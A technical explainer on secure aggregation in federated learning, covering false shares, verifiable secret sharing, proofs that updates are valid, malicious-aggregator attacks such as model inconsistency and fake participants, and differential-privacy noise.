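In May 2026, Google Research announced a system of this type for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. Google wants to use the system to measure how well the service's classifiers work. Each phone sends one message, encrypted with a lattice scheme in which adding ciphertexts adds both the data and the keys, and small committees of phones help decrypt the total. The announcement doesn't mention Willow, but Adrià Gascón and Mariana Raykova, who wrote it, also worked on that protocol.

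The system adds noise to the total before anyone can read it, as Bell-Clark and colleagues recommended. It also runs the aggregation in a trusted execution environment, which can prove to outsiders that it is running the published code. The Willow paper listed such hardware as a possible verifier. Researchers regularly find ways to extract data from these environments, so Google uses the encryption to keep individual reports unreadable even inside them.

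## When participants send false shares or harmful updates

A hostile participant can do more damage by sending a wrong answer than by dropping out, because the aggregator can see when an answer is missing. Suppose the aggregator in Google's 2017 protocol uses 67 shares to rebuild Carla's self-mask seed, and one of them is false. It gets a different seed, which expands into an unrelated mask, and subtracting that mask turns the whole sum into noise. The aggregator can check a rebuilt secret key against the matching public key, but it can't check a self-mask seed this way because the seed has no public counterpart.

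### Recovering a secret when some shares are false

The first example split the secret 7 among five parties with a threshold of three, giving them the shares 15, 2, 30, 6 and 23 modulo 31. Suppose party 3 sends 18 instead of 30. If the aggregator uses the shares of parties 1, 2 and 3, it gets 3 · 15 − 3 · 2 + 18 = 57, or 26 modulo 31, and it cannot tell from this number alone that a share was false.

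With a fourth share, from party 4, the aggregator can tell that somebody lied, because no polynomial of degree at most 2 passes through all four points. It can't tell who lied, because the four possible groups of three shares give the secrets 7, 26, 0 and 10, and it has no reason to prefer one of them.

With a fifth share, the aggregator can identify the true polynomial, which passes through the four genuine points. Any other polynomial of degree at most 2 meets the true one at no more than two points, so it can fit at most three shares, two genuine and one false. The aggregator looks for the polynomial that fits four shares and recovers the 7.

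In general, suppose the aggregator receives m shares and e of them are false. The true polynomial fits m − e shares. A wrong one fits at most t − 1 genuine shares and all e false ones. The true polynomial is therefore sure to fit more shares than any other if

m ≥ t + 2e.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent rule from the theory of Reed–Solomon codes, which are error-correcting codes with the same structure as Shamir's shares. Standard decoding algorithms for these codes find the right polynomial quickly, without trying every group of t shares.

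With 100 participants, a threshold of 67 and 20 dropouts, the aggregator receives 80 shares, 13 more than it needs. Correcting each false share takes two extra shares, so the aggregator can correct at most six. A seventh false share could make the secret unrecoverable. The next table compares this limit with the number of colluders that the same threshold withstands when the aggregator lies.

| Threshold | Colluders withstood | False shares corrected after 20 dropouts |
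|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 14 |
| 61 | 21 | 9 |
| 67 | 33 | 6 |
| 75 | 49 | 2 |
| 80 | 59 | 0 |

A high threshold protects secrecy but makes sabotage easier. At t = 67, the protocol preserves secrecy even if 33 participants tell the aggregator everything they know, but seven participants can ruin the result by sending false shares.

An operator should probably expect the same people to send both false shares and harmful updates. If the aggregator is honest but curious, t only has to exceed the number of hostile participants, n_C, so after 20 dropouts a threshold of 27 tolerates 26 hostile participants. If the aggregator lies, t must also be greater than (n + n_C)/2, and the protocol can tolerate at most 11, at a threshold of 56.

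### Commitments that expose a false share

Error correction doesn't help if the shares were wrong from the start. Suppose Dan tries to sabotage the sum by sending everyone random numbers as the shares of his seed. The others return exactly what they received, but no polynomial of the right degree fits those numbers.

Verifiable secret sharing lets the recipients notice this at once. In a scheme that Paul Feldman published in 1987, the owner of a secret also publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial, by raising a fixed number g to the power of that coefficient. Party j can then check its share f(j), because

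g^f(j) = g^s · (g^a₁)^j · (g^a₂)^(j²) · …

The Flamingo example used the key 7 and the polynomial f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11. The key's owner would publish 2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8 modulo 23. The second member, whose share is 2, would compute 2² = 4 and compare it with 13 · 8² = 832, which is also 4 modulo 23. If the member had received 5 instead, it would have computed 2⁵ = 9 and known that the share was false.

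The aggregator can run the same check on the shares that helpers return. It then discards each false share and needs only t genuine ones, so the rule becomes m ≥ t + e. In the example with 80 shares and a threshold of 67, it can tolerate 13 false shares instead of six.

Feldman's scheme requires a commitment for every polynomial coefficient and a lot of slow arithmetic. The robust variant of *ACORN* uses this scheme among neighbours. For 1,000 participants with 40 neighbours each, Ma and colleagues estimate that its aggregator needs 1.6 million elliptic-curve multiplications, which take about 40 seconds to compute.

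Feldman's commitments also let anyone test a guess at the secret by raising g to the power of the guess and comparing the result with the commitment. This is harmless for a long random key, but an entry of an update may have only a few thousand possible values, few enough to try them all. The Pedersen commitments used in Willow prevent this by mixing in a random number.

### Checking an update that nobody may see

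Dan can also follow the protocol and submit a harmful update. If a thousand participants send entries between −6 and 6, and Dan sends 6,000, he can outweigh everyone else. He might want to make the model useless or plant a backdoor, such as one that makes it classify certain cars as birds. Without secure aggregation, the server could inspect his update and reject it.

The usual defence against harmful updates is to limit the size of each entry in the update vector, the vector's overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), or both. Bell and colleagues review several studies of such limits. The limits work well against attackers who scale up an update to overwrite the model, and against attempts to reduce its overall accuracy. They don't stop an attacker who keeps submitting normal-sized updates that teach the model to misclassify rare inputs.

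Participants can prove, without revealing their updates, that they respect the limits. To show that an entry x lies between −B and B, Dan proves that he knows three whole numbers whose squares add up to 4B² + 1 − 4x². If x is within the limit, this sum is positive and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every such number is a sum of three squares. With a limit of 6 and an entry of 5, the sum is 145 − 100 = 45, or 25 + 16 + 4. An entry of 7 would give −51, which is not a sum of squares. Since the proof uses modular arithmetic, Dan must also show that his numbers are too small to wrap around, but a rougher proof that takes less computation is enough.

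Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let the participants do the checking. In EIFFeL, each participant splits its whole update, and a proof that the update is valid, into shares for all the others. Together they can test any condition that consists of additions and multiplications, not just a size limit. If a participant receives a false share from Dan, it flags him on a public bulletin board:

- If more participants flag Dan than could possibly be malicious, at least one of them is honest, and the aggregator excludes him.
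- If fewer do, each of them publishes the disputed share. Anyone can check it against Dan's commitments and see who lied.

Malicious participants could flag Carla to get her shares published, but they can publish only the shares they already hold, which are too few to rebuild her update.

EIFFeL works as long as fewer than a third of participants are malicious. With 100 participants and 32 attackers, the threshold is 33. Up to 32 of the 99 participants who check an update can return false answers, and correcting that many takes at least 33 + 2 · 32 = 97 answers. A threshold this low would be dangerous in Google's protocol, where a lying aggregator could show different lists to different people. EIFFeL prevents this by having everyone read the same bulletin board.

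The drawback is that participants must transfer much more data. With 100 participants and updates of 10,000 entries, each participant transfers 94 megabytes, compared with 31 kilobytes for an unprotected update. The traffic grows with the square of the number of participants. Bell and colleagues extrapolate that each participant would transfer 240 gigabytes with 1,000 participants and updates of 262,000 entries.

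*ACORN* keeps the neighbour graph and has each participant prove to the aggregator that its masked update is valid. The proofs are short, adding at most 5% to participants' traffic in four training tests, but they take time to compute. A participant's computing time per round, including training, rose from 1.2 to 6.6 seconds for a model with 19,000 parameters and from 285 to more than 510 seconds for one with 818,000 parameters.

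Bell and colleagues implemented the ACORN-detect variant, in which the aggregator stops the round as soon as a check fails. Dan can therefore prevent the aggregator from computing a sum, though he can't distort it. Ma and colleagues also found that a badly timed dropout makes the final check fail even if everyone is honest, and added a round to fix this.

The other variant, ACORN-robust, removes cheats and continues without them. Neighbours must commit to the same pairwise mask, so the aggregator detects a mismatch if at least one of the two is honest. Finding all the cheats takes several rounds, increasing with the logarithm of the group's size. To remove a cheat's update, the aggregator recovers both its self-mask and its pairwise masks. A lying aggregator could therefore accuse Carla of cheating and read her update, so Bell and colleagues claim privacy only against an honest-but-curious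 aggregator.

### Armadillo: removing cheats in three rounds

Armadillo also removes cheats, but it keeps Flamingo's committee and three rounds, of which only the first involves all participants. Like Willow, it uses a fresh key for each participant instead of pairwise masks:

1. Each participant encrypts its update and splits the key into packed shares for the committee members. It sends everything to the aggregator in one message, with commitments to the shares. It also proves that the update is within the limits, that the encryption is correct and that the shares lie on a polynomial of the right degree.
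2. The aggregator discards participants whose proofs fail and forwards the other participants' shares. Each committee member compares its shares with the commitments and complains about any that don't match.
3. The aggregator tells all the members which participants to leave out. Each member adds up its shares of the remaining keys and returns the total. The aggregator corrects any false totals, rebuilds the sum of the keys and decrypts the sum of the updates.

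Members must complain about bad shares because Dan could send good shares to some members and bad ones to others. If each member just left out the bad shares it received, the members would add up different sets of keys, and their totals could not be combined correctly. But a dishonest member could falsely complain about Carla to get her removed. A member must therefore reveal the share it complains about and prove that it decrypted the share correctly, so that the aggregator can tell whether the member or the sender lied.

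Dan might try to exploit this by copying Carla's encrypted shares and submitting them as his own, with commitments that don't match. The members would then complain and reveal her shares. Armadillo prevents this by tying each encrypted share to its sender and the training round, so a copy under Dan's name is invalid.

Dan can now influence the sum only by misreporting his data within the permitted range. In Ma and colleagues' tests, each entry had to be between −6 and 6, and an update's Euclidean length could be at most 512. An update of 16,000 entries all equal to 6 would have a length of about 760, so he couldn't set every entry to its limit.

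The committee in these tests had 512 members, and each participant packed a key of 256 numbers into a single polynomial of degree 331. The shares of any 76 members reveal nothing about a key, and rebuilding the sum takes 332 genuine shares. Error correction works if the number of absent members plus twice the number of lying members is at most 512 − 332 = 180. The committee could, for instance, lose 60 members and correct false totals from another 60. If at most 5% of the population is corrupt and at most 5% drops out, a random committee exceeds these limits with a probability of 2⁻⁵².

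As in Flamingo, the committee enforces a separate minimum number of contributors. At the same rates, in a round with 1,000 participants, a committee member stops if it receives shares from fewer than 900 of them.

### Why Armadillo needs an honest-but-curious aggregator

A lying aggregator could abuse the complaint process by forwarding Carla's genuine shares with false commitments. Honest members would then complain and reveal the shares, and with enough shares the aggregator could rebuild her key.

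Ma and colleagues also argue that the usual technique for proving security against a lying aggregator breaks down once participants have to prove that their inputs are valid, unless the commitments have a secret trapdoor. Such proofs, including the one for the 2017 protocol, usually rely on a simulator adjusting a random oracle's outputs afterwards. The simulator can no longer change an output once a participant has committed to it and proved that it is correct. This problem would affect ACORN-detect, for which Bell and colleagues claim privacy against a lying aggregator. They refer to a formal proof in the full version of their paper, but Ma and colleagues write that no formal proof exists. The argument concerns one proof technique and isn't an attack. Ma and colleagues accept that a protocol may be able to combine input validation with privacy against a lying aggregator.

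### Armadillo's measurements

On an Apple M4 processor, an Armadillo participant took about 1.1 seconds to compute its message for an update of 1,000 entries and 15 seconds for one of 16,000, about 1.6 times as long as in ACORN-robust. Most of that time went to proving that numbers were within their limits. The messages were 166 and 660 kilobytes, respectively. A committee member took 0.08 seconds to check the shares of 1,000 participants.

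Armadillo offsets its extra computing by having fewer rounds, so the aggregator spends less time waiting for participants. A protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose 3.3% of participants per round over three rounds, but only 1.1% per round over nine. With nine rounds, the aggregator therefore has to wait longer for stragglers in each one. Ma and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 participants, of whom 1 to 10% were corrupt.

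| | Armadillo | ACORN-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 9 to 13 |
| Waiting time per round | 12 s | 22.5 to 25.5 s |
| Total time | 37 to 55 s | at least 203 to 341 s |

Armadillo was 3.9 to 8.9 times as fast as ACORN-robust. Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computing times by counting operations. They left out its aggregator's computing time, which favours ACORN-robust. These estimates have little effect on the comparison because waiting accounts for nearly all of the difference.

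They didn't run EIFFeL, because each participant's workload grows with the square of the group's size. According to published message sizes for 10,000 entries, an Armadillo participant would send about 460 kilobytes, while an EIFFeL participant would send 94 megabytes in a group of only 100. In a group of that size, a participant would send 365 kilobytes with ACORN-robust and 47 kilobytes with ACORN-detect. However, EIFFeL can check more complicated conditions, and its designers claim that it protects privacy even against a lying aggregator.

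### A committee instead of an aggregator

*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) removes the aggregator. Its example is a group of banks that want to train a fraud detector together. Because the banks compete, none would trust another to run the server, and each might submit bad updates if that served its interests.

In each round, the participants randomly choose a committee from among themselves, large enough that an honest majority is almost certain. The tests used a committee of 46 for the simplest aggregation method. It would need 60 members to tolerate 10% of the honest ones dropping out. Every participant splits its update into verifiable shares, one for each member, and proves to the committee that the update has the permitted form. The members compute the new model from the shares and send it to everyone. Participants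 accept the version that most members report.

A single member holds only one share of each update, so it learns nothing about any individual update and can't alter one without being caught. It also can't leave out a participant or falsify the result, because the honest majority would report a different result. Everyone, including the members, learns the combined result.

The committee can also compute more than sums. Franzese and colleagues adapted three aggregation methods designed to withstand harmful updates. The one that uses the fewest resources is robust stochastic aggregation (RSA, unrelated to the cipher). For each parameter, a participant sends only a 1 if its own model's value is higher than the shared model's, or a 0 if it is lower. However extreme Dan's update is, he gets one vote per parameter. If 60 of 100 participants vote 1, the result is 60 − 40 = 20 in favour of raising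 the value.

A vote x is valid if it is 0 or 1, which are the only values for which x · (1 − x) is zero. The members use their shares to compute this product for each vote, multiply each product by a random number, and open only the sum. If the sum is zero, the votes are almost certainly all valid, because the random factors make it very unlikely that invalid votes cancel out. The members avoid most of the work of a full proof because they don't have to check how Dan arrived at his votes. Every combination of 0s and 1s could have come from some update, and the method is designed to tolerate bad updates.

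With 1,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, aggregation took about 46 seconds of CPU time per round. This figure applies only to RSA and excludes training. The time grows in proportion to both the number of participants and the number of parameters. Franzese and colleagues expect training to take upwards of 1,000 rounds. At this rate, aggregation would take nearly 13 hours of CPU time.

Per round, RSA was about 30 times as fast as centred clipping, which cuts off extreme values, and six times as fast as FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed from trusted data. But in tests on handwritten characters with 50 participants, ten of them malicious, the other two methods finished training sooner because they needed far fewer rounds, and they produced more accurate models.

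The protocol lets any number of participants drop out, as long as those who remain satisfy the assumptions of the chosen aggregation method. The minimum number of contributors therefore depends on the defence against harmful updates, while the secret-sharing threshold is a number of committee members. Participants also need secure connections to one another. Banks can easily set these up, but phones that can communicate only through a server would need the aggregator again, at least to relay messages.

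## What an aggregator can still learn from a sum over enough parties

The security proofs for these protocols show that the aggregator learns nothing beyond the sum, but they don't cover what the aggregator can infer from the sum. If 99 of 100 updates are zero, the sum equals the remaining update, even if every key, share and signature is valid. A minimum number of contributors protects a contributor's update only if the aggregator doesn't know the other updates and they are large enough to hide it.

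### Different models for different people

Carla's update depends on her data and on the model the aggregator sends her, so the aggregator can influence it. The proofs, however, treat updates as fixed inputs. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious aggregator can use this influence to get around even a perfect secure aggregation protocol, without any colluders.

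In the first attack, the aggregator sends Carla the genuine model and everyone else an altered one that produces a zero gradient on any data. The others train as usual, mask their zeros and sign the list of contributors, so the sum over all 100 people equals Carla's update. The attack takes one round per victim and works as well with a million participants as with a hundred.

Carla can't detect this attack, but the other 99 participants can, because training hardly ever produces an all-zero gradient by accident. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that participants who get one should leave the protocol. If the threshold is 67 and all 99 leave, the run stops, so the threshold does protect Carla in this case.

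Their second attack is much harder to notice. The aggregator prepares Carla's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient only if a particular image is in her training batch. Everyone else's model gives those two parameters no gradient, so the aggregator can tell from the two corresponding entries of the sum whether Carla has the image. In the image classifier that Pasquini and colleagues tested, two parameters were about 0.0007% of the total. Honest training also leaves many entries at zero, so participants can't reliably spot the tampering.

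Pasquini and colleagues tested the detector on six combinations of three image collections, using one collection as the private data and another to prepare the detector. They tried 50 target images for each combination. The detector never missed a target that was in the batch. Including false alarms, its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst case. The number of other participants does not affect these figures. Most false alarms came from images that resembled the target, so the attacker learns something about Carla's data even from a false alarm.

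To prevent both attacks, participants must make sure they all have the same model. They can sign a hash of the model they received and compare hashes, which adds a round of messages unless they combine it with the exchange of keys. Pasquini and colleagues also propose a method that needs no extra round. Each pair of participants computes its mask from their common secret and the model, so the masks cancel only if both have the same model.

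For example, suppose that Ana and Ben's secret gives the mask 41 with the genuine model and 73 with the altered one. If we ignore self-masks, Ana, who has the genuine model, sends 12 + 41 = 53. Ben has the altered model and his update has shrunk to zero, so he sends 0 − 73, which is 27 modulo 100. The total is 80 instead of 12, and the aggregator can't correct it because it knows neither mask.

Protocols without pairwise masks need a different check. Ma and colleagues suggest that each participant in Armadillo send a hash of its model to the committee, which takes a majority vote and leaves out anyone whose hash differs from the majority's. In the protocol of Sultan and colleagues, participants compare authentication codes for the model and stop if any differ.

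Pasquini and colleagues' fixes require a public-key infrastructure (PKI), since the aggregator could otherwise forge the messages or pose as the other participants. They also don't suit asynchronous training, which deliberately combines updates computed from different versions of the model. The aggregator can still send everyone the same tampered model, which could reveal that somebody in the group has a certain image, though not who.

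### Invented participants

An aggregator that can invent participants doesn't need to tamper with the model. It can group Carla with fake participants whose updates it knows, as in the attack on Willow. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes this attack and cites earlier work showing that an attacker can add any number of fake devices to real deployments.

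With 100 participants, the aggregator needs 99 fake ones to isolate Carla's update in the sum. It needs far fewer to break the 2017 protocol's threshold. At t = 67, the protocol withstands 33 colluders, but 34 fake participants are enough for the aggregator to rebuild both of Carla's secrets.

A PKI helps only if whoever runs it checks that each key belongs to a separate person or device. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, objects that this merely moves the trust to another organisation, which an attacker could bribe, compromise or impersonate.

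Even an honest directory is not enough if the aggregator chooses who takes part. If 100 of 10,000 registered participants are fake, the aggregator could invite Carla and 99 of the fakes. In Flamingo, the protocol determines who takes part in each round, possibly using public randomness. *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues) nevertheless calls a PKI and a trustworthy way of choosing participants "very big assumptions" when the server is malicious.

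Willow has no directory of contributors, so its verifiers can't recognise fake ones. Bell-Clark and colleagues therefore suggest that a group whose members are mostly honest add random noise to the sum, while the verifiers check that the noise is included. The decryptors could be this group. If fewer than half of 100 decryptors collude, the aggregator doesn't know the noise that at least 51 of them added. With enough noise, Carla's update stays hidden even if everyone else in the sum is fake.

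This protection requires decryptors to upload more data, because each noise vector is as long as an update. For an update with 100,000 entries, a decryptor would have to upload about four times as much data as it otherwise transfers in total. However, checking the identities of 100 committee members is much easier than checking those of a million contributors.

Gilbert would have each participant add noise in proportion to the number of participants. In a large group, most of the noise averages out in the shared model, but each individual update stays noisy enough to defeat the reconstruction attacks known in 2022. A participant's protection then doesn't depend on the other participants being real. However, if the server tells participants how many others there are, it could understate the number so that they add less noise. Resisting known attacks is also a weaker guarantee than a mathematical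 limit on what any attack can reveal.

### Subtracting one round from another

Training takes many rounds, and the aggregator can compare their sums. If the updates from Ana, Ben and Carla add up to 67 in one round, and those from only Ana and Ben add up to 42 in the next, Carla's update must be 25, provided that nobody's update has changed.

The groups don't have to differ by only one person. Suppose that each round covers exactly two of the three:

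| Round | Contributors | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben | 42 |
| 2 | Ana and Carla | 37 |
| 3 | Ben and Carla | 55 |

Suppose an aggregator learns that Ana's and Ben's updates sum to 42, Ana's and Carla's to 37, and Ben's and Carla's to 55. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 24, which is twice Ana's update, so hers is 12, Ben's is 30 and Carla's is 25. Each sum met a minimum of two contributors, but together they reveal every update. Similarly, 100 rounds that each cover a different group of 67 from the same 100 people give 100 equations for 100 unknown updates, which is usually enough to solve for all of them.

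In real training, updates change from round to round. If Ben's update has risen to 31 and Carla's to 26 by the third round, the third sum is 57 and the calculation gives 11 for Ana instead of 12. The attack therefore works best when updates barely change. Pasquini and colleagues describe a version by Lam and colleagues in which the server keeps sending the same model. This version also requires participants to reuse the same data each time and the server to have extra information about who took part.

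An attacker may need only a few numbers calculated from each update, rather than the whole update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) separates only numbers that help detect a particular property of a participant's data. It trains a detector for each round and combines the results. This detected whether a record was in a participant's data more accurately than first separating the complete updates.

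*Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) treats the problem as choosing the right groups. Its selection rule considers who took part in each earlier round and who is available now, and the server skips a round if too few people can take part. Ma and colleagues describe the proposed remedy as partitioning the participants. For example, an operator could divide them into fixed batches of ten and always include or leave out a whole batch. No matter how the aggregator then adds and subtracts the sums, all ten members of a batch get the same weight, so it can never isolate fewer than ten people.

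Partitioning makes it harder to fill a round. If each person is unavailable 10% of the time, all ten members of a batch are available only 35% of the time. With batches of five, all members are available 59% of the time, but the aggregator can then isolate sums over five people. If one member of a ten-person batch drops out during a round, comparing the sum of the other nine updates with another sum can expose the missing member's update. Participants would therefore have to reject any list that contains only part of a batch. *Securing Secure Aggregation* assumes an honest-but-curious server, which would follow such a rule without being forced to.

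A small, fixed group can avoid the problem by having every member take part in every round. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a group of pharmaceutical companies that relies on this. A dishonest company may still learn from the combined model that one of the others used a certain training example, but it can't tell which company did as long as nobody misses a round. The companies also rely on legal controls.

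Phones can't be relied on to be available for every round, but in a large population they don't need to be. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a phone in a large deployment will probably take part only once, which gives the aggregator nothing to compare. The risk is greatest when a few dozen or a few hundred parties train together for a long time.

### What an honest sum gives away

The sum contains information about the participants' data even when the aggregator follows the protocol and every participant is real. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two benefits of adding updates together: the individual contributions blur together, and the aggregator can't tell whose data it has recovered.

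Summing over many participants can do little to hide their individual examples. In FedSGD, where each update is a gradient, the weighted sum of the updates equals the gradient for all the participants' examples pooled, as long as the model processes each example separately. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, which recovers nearly all the images in batches of up to 128, should therefore work equally well on 128 people with one image each. If each participant contributes only one image, requiring at least 100 contributors might hide who owns each image without hiding the images themselves.

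A large enough group protects text against the DAGER attack, whose token limit depends on the model's hidden dimension. If the dimension is 768, 34 people with 20 tokens each (680 in total) are still within that limit, while 100 such people (2,000 tokens) are well beyond it.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studies question-answering systems, also tested a server that sees only sums of gradients. The server could still extract information about the kind of data the participants held.

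An attacker often wants to know only whether a particular person's data is in the sum. *DeSIA* (2025) sets this up as a game. The defender tosses a coin to decide whether to leave out the target or somebody else, then publishes the totals. The attacker guesses who was left out. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to totals that include the target than to totals that don't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the attacker is always right.

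A simplified calculation shows how the result depends on the size of the group. Suppose the attacker knows what Carla's update would look like, perhaps because they have the photo she may have trained on. Each update has m independent entries with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker multiplies each entry of the sum by the corresponding entry of Carla's suspected update and adds up the products. This score averages m if her update is in the sum and zero if it isn't. The updates of h other honest people add noise with a standard deviation of √(hm), so the two cases are √(m/h) standard deviations apart. This gives the following AUCs.

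| Other honest contributors | 100 independent entries | 1,000 entries | 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.89 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

A group of 100 hides a short list of numbers fairly well but a long one hardly at all, because each additional entry gives the attacker more evidence. Real updates have far more entries than the lists in the table, but those entries are strongly correlated, so the table points to a risk without predicting how well an attack on a real update would work. Carla's update usually combines many training examples. To detect a single example, the attacker has to pick it out from all the others in the round, so in that case h is the number of examples rather than people.

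The finished result can also leak information about whose data was used. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a method for finding common patterns in donors' immune cells across several institutions. Secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution, but the published patterns tend to fit the donors whose data produced them better than they fit other people. The paper uses this difference to test for membership and measures the test's AUC over 30 splits of donors into members and non-members.

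### A limit on what one person can change

Differential privacy sets a limit on such inferences, whatever the attacker already knows. It requires the result to be random, and almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

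Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Carla's record was used, then, ignoring δ, a result with ε = 1 can raise this to at most 73%, and a result with ε = 8 can raise it to at most 99.97%. Processing the result further cannot weaken the guarantee.

To achieve this, participants first scale down any update whose length exceeds a limit K, so that nobody can change the sum by more than K. Someone then adds random noise from a bell curve to each entry. For a single sum, Capano and colleagues give the required variance as

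σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · K²/ε².

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation of the noise is about 4.8 times K. It doesn't depend on the number of participants, so the noise in the average update shrinks as the group grows. Privacy losses add up over the rounds, although better accounting methods give much lower totals than adding each round's ε.

The guarantee also depends on whether it covers individual records or everything a user contributes. Only six of the 22 designs that Capano and colleagues reviewed protect all of a user's data, while the others protect individual records. If ε = 1 for each record and Carla contributes ten, ε for all her data can reach 10. Limiting the length of her whole update, instead of the gradient for each record, avoids this problem.

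### How the threshold sets the noise

If the aggregator adds noise after unmasking the sum, it has already seen the exact result. If each participant adds enough noise to protect its own update, the total noise is so large that the model learns much less. With secure aggregation, each participant can instead add a small portion of the noise before masking its update. A single portion doesn't protect anyone, but the aggregator sees only the sum, which contains all the portions.

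Colluders can omit their portions of the noise or reveal them to the aggregator, so only honest participants' noise counts toward the required variance. If a sum is guaranteed to contain at least h honest inputs, each participant must add noise with 1/h of that variance. Capano and colleagues express the same rule by dividing the required variance by the number of participants minus colluders and dropouts. The 2017 protocol tolerates n − t dropouts among n participants, so with n_C colluders the divisor is t − n_C, the guaranteed number of honest inputs.

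With 100 participants, 33 colluders and t = 67, h is 34, so each participant adds 1/34 of the required variance. If 33 honest participants drop out and the colluders' noise doesn't count, the remaining 34 honest participants provide exactly enough. But if all 100 contribute noise, the total variance is 100/34 (about 2.9) times what is needed. The table gives the excess for other thresholds.

| Colluders | Threshold t | Guaranteed honest inputs h | Total variance if all 100 add noise | Standard deviation |
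|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 51 | 2.0 times the requirement | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 61 | 41 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 33 | 67 | 34 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 33 | 34 | 1 | 100 times | 10 times |

A higher threshold therefore allows a more accurate model but tolerates fewer dropouts. The last row uses the lowest threshold that protects the keys from an honest-but-curious aggregator with 33 colluders. This threshold guarantees only one honest input, so each participant has to add all the required noise itself, as it would without secure aggregation. An operator can avoid this by setting a separate, higher minimum for the number of contributors. In the Flamingo example, with at least 800 honest updates from 1,000 participants, the total noise variance is at most 1.25 times the requirement.

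Divided noise protects Carla better when a malicious aggregator sends the other participants altered models than when it replaces them with fake ones. Altered models make the other participants' updates vanish, but those participants still add their noise, so the sum remains noisy. Pasquini and colleagues point out that whatever the sum reveals must then be about Carla. Fake participants add no noise. With h = 34, Carla's own portion then has only 17% of the required standard deviation, and her ε is roughly six times as high as intended. The attack in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* can therefore defeat both secure aggregation and divided noise with the same fake devices.

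### What the noise costs

Capano and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost in training a network with about 90,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Each round used 100 of the 1,000 participants. Without noise, the model was right 92.3% of the time.

| Who adds the noise | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added once, to the sum | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Divided among participants, allowing for 50 colluders | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
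| Divided among participants, allowing for 99 colluders | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Each participant protects its own update | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

Allowing for 50 colluders doubles the total variance, which lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points at ε = 1 but only two to three at the weaker privacy settings. A guarantee of 34 honest inputs requires somewhat more noise, so accuracy would probably be a little lower than in the second row. Allowing for 99 colluders makes the model almost useless at ε = 1. On pictures of clothing, a harder task, allowing for 50 colluders lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 69.5% at ε = 1 and from 82.7 to 82.3% at ε = 8.

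Adding divided noise takes little computing time. In Capano and colleagues' tests, processing one batch took 0.19 seconds without differential privacy and 0.25 seconds with it. Generating the noise accounted for only 0.005 seconds of the increase, and much of the rest came from calculating and limiting a separate gradient for each example.

Several servers can instead generate the noise jointly, so that no server has access to it and colluders can't subtract any of it. The total noise is then exactly the amount needed, which gives the accuracy in the first row. But joint generation raised the time per batch to 3.1 seconds, about twelve times as long as with divided noise. A single semi-trusted server could generate the noise with only about 10% more time, but participants would have to trust it not to share the noise with anyone who sees the result.

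Masked updates consist of whole numbers, so the noise must too. Capano and colleagues recommend noise from the Skellam distribution, which is the difference between two random counts. The sum of many small Skellam portions also follows a Skellam distribution, which makes the total easy to analyse. According to the review, Skellam noise matches the accuracy of bell-curve noise with only 16 bits per entry. Rounded bell-curve noise does not keep the same type of distribution when summed, and it gives a much weaker privacy guarantee when thousands of participants each add a small portion.

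### Noise that spans many rounds

Adding fresh noise in every round is wasteful, because the model after each round depends on the running total of the updates. Suppose an operator publishes these totals over 1,024 rounds. Data from the first round is in every total, so with simple accounting each total can use only 1/1,024 of the privacy budget ε and needs a lot of noise.

Ball and colleagues describe a better method, which adds noise to the sums of blocks of one, two, four, eight and more rounds. The total for the first seven rounds is then the sum of the blocks for the first four, the next two and the seventh. Each person's data is in only about ten of these blocks, so each block can use about a tenth of the privacy budget. Successive totals share blocks, so their noise is correlated. Google already trains keyboard models with correlated noise, but relies on a trusted server to add the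 noise.

Ordinary secure aggregation can't easily do this without such a server, because phones from one round may be gone when a later round needs their noise. In Ball and colleagues' protocol, the server stores encrypted sums of updates and noise, and each group of participants passes shares of the decryption key to the next. Participants help decrypt only the noisy totals. The security proof assumes that participants follow the protocol. Ball and colleagues suspect that the protocol also withstands malicious participants if there is a public-key infrastructure and a sound way to choose participants, but they leave resistance to Sybil attacks to future work.
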